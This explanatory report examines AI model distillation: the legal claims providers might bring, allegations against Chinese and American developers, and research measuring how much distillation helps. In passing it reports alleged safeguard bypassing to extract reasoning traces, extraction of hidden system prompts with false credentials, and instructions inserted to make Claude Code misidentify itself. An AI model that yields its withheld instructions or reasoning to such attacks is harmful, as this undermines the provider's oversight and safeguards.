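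In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco relied on a different form of preemption, which applies when a state-law claim would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. Bright Data had collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X had only a non-exclusive licence to the posts, which belonged to its users. Alsup held that X was trying to build a "private copyright system" through standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people. X wanted to exclude others from posts it did not own. Its terms left no room for fair use and restricted the use of material that copyright leaves free, such as user names and counts of likes.

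Henderson and Lemley argue that competition clauses have all three faults. Providers claim control over text that probably has no copyright, they restrict customers after telling them they own the outputs, and they would deny rivals the fair-use argument they make for themselves. This is Henderson and Lemley's best argument, and it applies to paid services as well as free ones. But it depends on one trial judge's opinion, which other judges need not follow, and the parties settled in June 2025 before an appeals court could review it. Alsup also said the ruling did not concern individually negotiated contracts between sophisticated companies.

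### The best case for enforcement

A provider would have its strongest case against an American company that clicked to accept the terms, paid for API access and used the answers to train a competing chatbot. Variant, though sympathetic to distillers, acknowledges that most courts treat a contract as having the extra element, and that the leading rulings against such contracts involved free public websites. A paying customer, by contrast, has received something in return for its promises. Henderson and Lemley also accept that some terms may be enforceable against a user who actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*.

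The outcome could depend on where the case is heard. Anthropic's terms choose California law for most business customers, but lawyers disagree about whether the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, would let copyright law override a contract. The legal scholar Guy Rub listed it in 2017 among the courts that seem not to, while Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that it had "perhaps" joined the courts that do.

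A recent decision in California favours providers, although Anthropic lost. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had collected users' posts to train Claude in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were not "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. She relied partly on the agreement's restrictions on "methods of access", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* adds that she found Reddit's ban on scraping for commercial use different in kind from copyright.

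If other judges follow Thompson's reasoning, Anthropic's terms should survive too. However, she was deciding only which court should hear the case, and Variant reports that Anthropic has raised preemption again in the state court. If Anthropic sued a distiller, it would have to argue the opposite, that copyright law does not override its own terms. Courts normally hold a party to an earlier position only if that position won, so Anthropic could reverse its position. The distiller's lawyers would still quote its earlier filings.

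Courts would be more likely to enforce some terms than the competition clause. Rules that require customers to give accurate account information, or forbid them to share accounts or evade blocks, concern access to the service and have little to do with copying. A ban on reverse engineering also has a fair chance of being enforced. A federal appeals court enforced one in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), although in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988) another had refused to let a state authorize such bans. A defendant could also argue that any of these restrictions violates competition law.

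Negotiated contracts avoid many of these difficulties because both companies could shape the terms, but companies still disagree about what the terms mean. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a suit by Fastcase, a legal-research company, against Alexi, which had licensed its data. Fastcase says Alexi exceeded the licence by using the data for a generative AI product, and Alexi says the agreement was never meant to prohibit this. An AI provider could prevent a similar argument by defining distillation in the contract.

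A competition clause is open to serious challenge, but a paying business would take a considerable risk by relying on a court to strike it down. The word "mirage" therefore overstates the weakness of these terms against direct customers.

### Trade secrets

A trade-secret claim requires information that is valuable because it is secret, reasonable efforts to protect it, and a defendant who acquired it by improper means. Federal law counts misrepresentation as improper, but not reverse engineering. Providers keep their weights and training methods secret, but a claim against a distiller is difficult because the distiller collects only the model's answers, which the provider gives to any customer who asks.

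In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the Eleventh Circuit held that the database could still be a trade secret and that taking quotes on this scale could be improper. A provider could make the same argument about millions of Claude's answers, especially if the distiller used false identities to get them.

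Sokhansanj thinks the comparison fails because Compulife owned a proprietary database and also alleged that the defendants had copied its software. Another difference is that enough insurance quotes would reproduce the database they came from, while a distiller's collection of answers contains only examples of the teacher model's output, not its weights. The provider would have to persuade a court that a large collection of such examples amounts to the trade secret behind them. Variant knows of no court that has accepted this.

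A provider would have a better claim over material it deliberately hides, such as full reasoning traces. Sokhansanj agrees that obtaining them would change the analysis, but sees no evidence that distillers have done so. The closest lawsuit is *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in Massachusetts in 2025. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, alleges that Doximity, a competitor, used false doctors' credentials to extract its hidden system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Even a ruling for OpenEvidence would not settle whether a model's ordinary answers can be secret.

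The provider must also prove that the defendant used the secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* compares AI models with a garden-hose case, in which a company that had never managed to make a compact hose released one after seeing the plaintiff's designs. The hose itself was evidence, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way to find out what it learned and from whom. A provider's logs may show which answers an account collected, but the provider would need the defendant's training records to show what the defendant did with them. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* calls the law in this area unsettled.

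### False accounts and computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Some courts used to treat any breach of a website's rules as a violation. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. Because the officer was entitled to use the database, using it for a forbidden purpose was not a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, a customer who trains a rival model on answers from a valid account does not violate the Act, though they may be breaking a contract.

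In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view probably did not violate the Act either, even after LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop. The decision is of limited use to distillers because commercial APIs require an account. LinkedIn did better with its contract claim. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had breached the user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

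A distiller faces much more legal risk if it returns under another name after the provider closes its account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated the Act by continuing to enter Facebook's systems after Facebook withdrew permission. Sokhansanj also points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's details to get through a state website's identity check. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. If Anthropic can show that they opened some of these accounts to evade a ban, it has a credible claim.

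Even then, the provider needs at least $5,000 in what the Act calls "loss". Variant notes that some courts count the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening defences, while others require harm to the computer systems. Anthropic would easily meet the threshold under the broader reading, but might not under the narrower one, since its servers process a distiller's requests like anyone else's.

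Some legal scholars have suggested that using clever prompts to make a model reveal something it would normally withhold could count as unauthorized access. Henderson and Lemley consider it a stretch to call this hacking when the user has a valid login and has only reworded a question.

False accounts may also support an ordinary fraud claim. The provider would have to show that the customer knowingly lied to get access, that the provider relied on the lie, and that it suffered a loss as a result. If a company in a country Anthropic does not serve gave a false location, Anthropic could easily show reliance, because it would have refused the account had it known the truth. Loss would be harder to prove, because a distiller who paid the full price can say that Anthropic received everything it charged for.

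Two other claims depend even more on the facts. A claim for unjust enrichment, meaning that someone unfairly gained at another's expense, tends to fail if the only unfairness was copying. A court dismissed such a claim against Meta for that reason in 2023, while Thompson allowed Reddit's claim because Reddit also alleged deception and evasion of safeguards. Trespass to a company's computers is harder to prove in California, where the plaintiff must show harm to the machines or to its legal interest in them. That harm may be hard to show when the requests were paid for, because they use capacity that the provider is in business to sell.

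### A dataset that changes hands

Suppose customer A has a paid Anthropic account. It collects 200,000 of Claude's answers, trains a competing chatbot on them, and posts the dataset on a public website. Company B, which has never had an Anthropic account, downloads the dataset and trains its own chatbot.

A has broken the competition clause. Anthropic can close the account and sue for breach of contract, and A can reply that copyright law preempts the claim. If Anthropic wins, its contract caps damages at the previous year's fees. A court might also order A to remove the dataset, but that would not delete the copies people had already made.

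The third part of Henderson and Lemley's argument is that Anthropic has hardly any claim against B, which never accepted its terms. Courts have sometimes held later owners of a particular object or copy of a program to conditions attached to it, but Claude's answers carry no such conditions. B has probably infringed no copyright, for the reasons above. It has not entered Anthropic's computers, so the CFAA does not apply, and anything secret in the answers stopped being secret when A published them. Anthropic could accuse B of causing A to break its contract, but A broke it before B was involved.

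The result could change if B had paid A to collect the answers. Anthropic could then argue that B had induced the breach, or that A was acting on B's behalf. Anthropic would need evidence of the arrangement, which may be hard to get when the answers have passed through several resellers.

If B later opens an Anthropic account for its office staff, it accepts terms that prohibit customers from using Anthropic's services to build a competitor. B could reasonably argue in court that it did not breach those terms, because it took the data from a website rather than from Anthropic's services. Anthropic could still close the account.

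Thinking Machines may be in a position like B's. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. If that is true, some of what Moonshot's Kimi learned from Claude may have passed to Inkling, which Thinking Machines trained partly on text from Kimi. But Thinking Machines did not need an agreement with Anthropic to use Kimi, and the allegation against Moonshot does not create one.

### European Union law

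EU copyright law also requires a human author's creative choices, so a provider would have the same trouble claiming copyright in its model's outputs. A separate EU right protects people who invest heavily in making a database, but it covers investment in gathering existing material rather than creating new material, so it is a poor fit for a model's answers.

In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had collected flight data from Ryanair's website even though the site's terms prohibited it. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a collection of data, EU database law does not stop its owner from restricting its use by contract, though national law may still limit such terms. This is nearly the opposite of Alsup's reasoning, which counted X's lack of a copyright against it. A provider might therefore find it easier to defend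 a competition clause against a business customer in Europe than in New York. Consumers have more protection because EU law does not hold them to unfair standard terms.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, like US law, permits people to study and test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. The permission for products in someone's possession does not apply if that person has a valid duty not to acquire the secret. Lawyers could argue about whether access to Claude through an API fits either description, and whether a standard competition clause creates such a duty.

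### What a provider could recover

A company that wins on liability may still recover little money. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge Alsup accepted that the terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim because the only loss X described in enough detail came from the collection and sale of the posts. He had held that copyright law governs those activities.

In a hypothetical case, an American developer using its own name pays Anthropic $40,000 in a year for answers and trains a rival chatbot on them. This saves the developer the $1 million it would have paid people to write training data. Anthropic loses $200,000 in profit when customers switch to the new chatbot, and spends $30,000 on an investigation.

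| Measure | Amount | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lost profit | $200,000 | Anthropic must prove that customers left because of the distillation, and its commercial terms exclude lost profits |
| The developer's savings | $1,000,000 | Courts seldom award these for breach of contract; trade-secret law allows them, but Anthropic must first identify a secret |
| A fee for permission to train | Unknown | There is no established price for permission to train a direct competitor |
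| Cost of the investigation | $30,000 | The CFAA may cover this, but only if the developer had no authorization |

The cap in Anthropic's contract limits what the company can recover under that contract to $40,000, whatever it proves. OpenAI would be in a better position on the same facts because its business agreement has exceptions for lost profits and wilful misconduct.

A court order may be more useful than damages. A judge could bar the developer from selling the chatbot or continuing to use the answers. Such an order works against a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but if the developer has released the weights, other people will already have copies.

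The companies that Anthropic accuses of the largest campaigns are in China, where a US court has little power. Anthropic would have to persuade the court that the court has authority over the defendant, obtain training records from abroad, and collect the money. Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, says that conduct outside the country would be "very challenging to address" through a US court (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). Variant expects that Anthropic could win judgments against such companies but rarely enforce them. A defendant with offices, money or large customers in the United States would have more to lose.

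Some possible defendants are in the United States. According to the Mondaq article, Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Henderson and Lemley suggest why a provider might hesitate to sue even a domestic defendant. Losing would show every customer that the competition clause was weak, and winning would strengthen the terms-of-service claims that websites bring against AI companies for collecting their data. They note that Google had not sued the companies reported to be scraping YouTube against its terms, perhaps because Google also depends on collecting other people's pages.

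## What copying of commercial models has been documented?

No provider seems to have sued anyone for distilling its models, so no judge has tested the evidence of copying. Most of the public record comes from the providers, who describe what they saw on their own services. The rest is US government statements, a few press reports and some admissions. Most of the accused companies are Chinese, and few of them have replied in any detail.

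### ByteDance in 2023

An early case became public in December 2023, when Alex Heath of The Verge reported, citing leaked documents, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had used OpenAI's API to train and evaluate its own language model. According to Heath, ByteDance had ordered the team building the model some months earlier to stop using GPT-generated text at any stage of development, but staff kept using the API in ways that broke OpenAI's terms.

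ByteDance replied that it had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in the project and removed it from its training data around mid-2023. It also said it had a licence from Microsoft to use the GPT models. OpenAI called ByteDance's use of the API minimal, but suspended the account while it investigated. ByteDance's reply confirms that some of the data had reached the training set, which account records alone could not have shown.

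### OpenAI and DeepSeek

According to Fortune (2025), rumours that DeepSeek had distilled other companies' models began when it released its V3 model in December 2024 and grew when it released R1 the next month. OpenAI declined to give Fortune details of its evidence. Bloomberg reported at the time that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people with possible links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but did not publish any.

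In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee quoted OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards on OpenAI's models to extract reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee's finding therefore depended at least partly on OpenAI's claims.

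OpenAI gave the same committee a longer account in a memo of 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences. It alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. According to a Reuters report carried by The News, it also alleged that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically "for distillation". Neither report gives the number of accounts or requests. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

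DeepSeek had answered part of the earlier allegation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not collected these on purpose. This does not contradict everything OpenAI alleges, because employees could have queried GPT to grade answers or to train some other model without R1 imitating GPT's reasoning.

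A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers, even if its developer never queried OpenAI's models. In 2023, xAI's Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies. An xAI engineer explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had picked some up by accident. This possibility weakens a popular piece of evidence against DeepSeek, that V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT.

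### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so these companies would have broken its rules whatever they did with the answers.

| Company | Exchanges | Capabilities sought | Company-specific evidence Anthropic cites |
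|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading by rubric, inoffensive rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

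MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about one percent. Anthropic argues that DeepSeek wanted the politically sensitive material to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot later began extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces.

The MiniMax case is the most revealing because Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies appears to have published a detailed reply to these allegations.

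Three leading American developers reported such activity that month, according to Just Security: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and attributed attempts of this kind to unnamed companies and researchers around the world.

### Anthropic's allegation against Alibaba

Anthropic made its largest allegation in a letter to US lawmakers dated 10 June 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

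If those figures are right, Alibaba's operators sent Claude about 640,000 requests a day, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in total. But that averages only about 26 requests per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. Anthropic's case therefore depends on showing that the accounts were coordinated.

In the letter, Anthropic also made predictions and political arguments that it cannot establish by counting requests. Lawfare reports that the company said the copying would help Chinese companies reach the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model sooner, turn American investment into a "massive subsidy" for competitors, and help China's armed forces.

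### What a provider can learn from its logs

Anthropic can reliably count exchanges from its logs and see what they were about. It has to infer which company was behind the accounts, and it says it did so with "high confidence" by comparing network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic has not published the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the match. It also did not define an "exchange", which might be a one-line question or one step in a long programming task.

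Anthropic's logs do not show what a recipient does with an answer. The recipient may train on it, use it as a score, compare it with the answers of its own model, or discard it. Developers routinely test rival models. In 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google's contractors were comparing Gemini's answers with Claude's. Google said this was evaluation and that it had not trained Gemini on Claude. Staff at an accused company may also simply prefer Claude for their daily work. Resellers add to the uncertainty by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, according to Anthropic.

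Anthropic has a good case that at least some of these companies collected Claude's answers to train on them, because the content of the prompts rules out some innocent explanations. Anthropic says that hundreds of coordinated accounts asked Claude tens of thousands of times, in varying words, to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. One such request would be unremarkable, but ordinary office work doesn't require that many. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude for the reasoning behind finished answers, which is hard to explain except as a way of making training data.

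To determine how much the answers shaped any finished model, an investigator would need the developer's training records or would have to train the model twice, with and without the data. Anthropic nevertheless stated in February that the progress of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It used the claim to defend export controls on AI chips, a policy it has long supported, arguing that Chinese progress should not count as evidence that the controls have failed.

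Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more cautious in her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She said there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that it was not clear from public information how much this helped them. She thought it was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up.

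### The US government's allegations

In April 2026 the White House said in a memo that it had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In June Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

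The most detailed government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (advisory AA26-251A), which the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The table below gives their main allegations, with the details for Z.AI from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

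| Company | Period | American models allegedly used | Capabilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Reasoning, writing, legal work, agents |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
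| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, three Gemini models | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Coding, agents |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

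The agencies allege that MiniMax, besides collecting answers, used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine software for its internal projects. Using a rival's coding agent this way is engineering help rather than distillation. The agencies also say MiniMax inserted instructions meant to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop their models, and more than an extra source of data. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak because a company can collect data on a huge scale and still owe most of its progress to its own research, computing power and other data. The agencies do not break down the volume by company or cite training records. They may have intelligence that they cannot publish, but their published evidence supports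 the claim that these companies distilled American models much better than the claim that their models depend on distillation.

Some of the details are also hard to accept as written. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but at least eight came out after R1's release in January 2025, so the original R1 cannot have been trained on them. Three of the eight, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, although the agencies say the activity ended in mid-2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025.

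Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs would normally break no agreement. It also has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. Mistakes like these do not refute the central allegation, but they are a reason to be careful about citing individual entries from the lists.

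The agencies call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of developing V3, whether or not DeepSeek used distillation.

It is unclear how much of the advisory is independent of the companies' own disclosures. SecureWorld notes that the agencies repeat the story of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours and refer to industry reports about networks of fraudulent accounts, both of which Anthropic had published in February. However, the agencies' entry for Alibaba concerns late 2025, while Anthropic's June allegation concerned requests that Alibaba's operators sent in the spring of 2026.

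The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this. They do not allege that the government directed it, and SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that the government even knew. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

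### American companies

American companies have trained on each other's outputs too. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, testified in 2026 that the company had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. This is evidence from the company that did the training, which providers' logs cannot supply. The testimony does not establish how much data xAI used or for which models. xAI's own terms forbid its customers from doing the same with Grok.

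In an earlier case, the American data company Databricks openly trained its first Dolly model, in March 2023, on 52,000 examples that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. The next month it released a version for commercial use, trained on about 15,000 examples written by its own employees, and explained that OpenAI's terms had been an obstacle to using the first one commercially.

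The Information reported in March 2023 that Jacob Devlin, a Google researcher, had resigned after warning executives that the company was training its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to the website ShareGPT. Google denied training Bard on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT.

Anthropic published figures on accounts and exchanges for the Chinese companies, but no provider appears to have done so for an American rival. The reason may be that American companies copy less, or that providers look harder for foreign copying and are more willing to publicize it. An American company can also open an account under its own name, so it does not need the false identities and resellers that help providers spot customers from countries they do not serve.

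A developer can unknowingly train on a rival's outputs by buying data that contains them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 online workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that between 33 and 46 percent of them had used a language model to do it. A vendor that hires such workers may sell a chatbot's answers as human writing, and neither the vendor nor the buyer would appear in the chatbot provider's logs.

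## How much does a developer gain from distillation?

A provider can use its logs to count the answers a company collected, but not to measure how much the company's model improved. Researchers have measured improvement by training a student model on a teacher model's answers and testing the student before and after. The results range from a small loss of accuracy to more than double the original score. They depend heavily on whether the answers include the teacher's reasoning and on how capable the student was before training.

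### Early copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023, open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed to be catching up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on roughly 87,000 conversations and answers, many of which users had posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written which answer judged about 70 percent of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

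Tests with fixed answers gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20 percent before imitation training and 15 percent after it, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. LLaMA had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13 percent of the time, and the imitation model did so 81 percent of the time. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors in such fluent, confident answers.

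Copying a narrow skill worked better. The same LLaMA model scored 27 after training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training on huge amounts of text, which produces the base model, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. They advised open developers to build better base models instead of imitating ChatGPT.

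### What reasoning traces changed

By 2025, open developers had better base models and could also get reasoning traces to train on. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking work through 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 of the reasoning traces, choosing hard questions from many fields. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on these. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

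They tested the student on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 questions. Qwen solved 8 before the training and 15 after it. It solved 17 when the researchers made it reason longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Gemini, the teacher, solved 18.

The student can't have learned much new mathematics from 1,000 examples, only 54 percent of which ended in an answer that the researchers' automatic grader accepted. It more likely learned to work at length and check its work, using mathematics it had already learned. Training on all 59,000 traces brought no substantial further gain, and training on 1,000 traces picked at random gave much worse results than training on the chosen ones.

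The comparison with 2023 mixes the effects of stronger students and of data that contained reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) separates them by training the same three-billion-parameter student, Llama-3.2-3B, on different material. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 0.8 percent untrained and 3.4 percent after training on questions and answers alone. With reasoning traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it scored between 52 and 55 percent. Traces couldn't fully make up for the model's small size on the harder MATH test, where it scored 11.3 percent with questions and answers alone and only 16.3 percent with the best traces, Claude's.

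*DistillGuard* (2026) used Qwen3-14B to teach Qwen2.5-7B and altered the teacher's output in nine ways. Only one change, removing the reasoning, clearly weakened distillation. It cut the measured effectiveness of distillation on a mathematics test to 46 percent of its normal level but made little difference on the two other tests.

### DeepSeek's comparison with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six small Qwen and Llama models using 800,000 samples. To test whether a small model could have done as well without distillation, it then took the base model of one of the six, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained it with reinforcement learning instead, for more than 10,000 rounds of 512 attempts each (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The table shows the percentage of questions each version solved.

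| Test | Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

This is the clearest public evidence that distillation can help a developer a great deal. With only ordinary fine-tuning, the student did better than a model that had made over five million attempts of its own. But the benefit was uneven. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 29 percent of the AIME questions, against 16 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but scored only 34 on the science questions, against Claude's 65.

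### Agents

Distilling an agent requires recordings of whole tasks, including each command the teacher ran and each result it got back. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 100,000 such recordings, made with GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The student's average score over seven tests rose from 22.8 to 44.8 percent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in Python software, rose from 29.1 to 54.0 percent. Its score on Aider Polyglot, another programming test, rose by less than four points.

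The researchers also ran more than 100 smaller experiments. Most used 10,000 recordings and an eight-billion-parameter student, and took about 160 chip-hours each. The choice of tasks mattered most. A student trained on recordings from the best of 95 task sources fixed 32 percent of a sample of SWE-bench faults, while one trained on recordings from the worst fixed none. Making more recordings of the same tasks stopped helping at around 30,000.

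GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of five candidate teachers on the tests but gave the worst results as a teacher. Its student fixed 21.7 percent of the sampled faults, compared with 28.0 percent for GLM-4.7's student and 33.3 percent for the student of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning, where Alibaba's QwQ-32B taught mathematics and programming better than R1 did, although R1 is the more capable model. Codex may have been a poor teacher because OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning. That can't explain why R1 was a worse teacher than QwQ, since both show their reasoning in full.

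### When reinforcement learning follows

Developers of leading models use reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Raoof and colleagues tested how the two combine by comparing four versions of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3. On three agent tests, the original model averaged 2.7 percent. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average to 3.6 percent, distillation alone to 15.1 percent, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning to 21.7 percent. The reinforcement learning after distillation took about 46 hours on 24 chips.

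Reinforcement learning works by rewarding a model's successes, so it does little for a model that almost never succeeds. In this case, distillation supplied the first successes and most of the total gain. Beren, who works on such training at the AI company Zyphra, instead credits reinforcement learning with the real leaps in capability in large models.

The size of the base model may explain the difference. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully from reinforcement learning alone. But the same method, with no starting examples, turned the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1-Zero, which solved 77.9 percent of the AIME questions, two percentage points less than the finished R1. A company with a base model that strong can train it to reason without distilling another model.

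The OpenAI answers in V3-Base's web data complicate this, and DeepSeek says the data also contained a good deal of reasoning. To check whether this mattered, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model existed. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. Reasoning can therefore develop without another model's traces, though the result was far below R1's.

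### Can a student pass its teacher?

In the experiments that used imitation alone, students mostly performed slightly worse than their teachers, as the students of R1 and Gemini did. This is expected, because the training rewards the student for predicting the teacher's text, including its mistakes. A developer can partly overcome this limit by discarding wrong answers or by using several teachers with different strengths. Reinforcement learning removes the limit because it rewards a correct answer whether or not the teacher would have found it.

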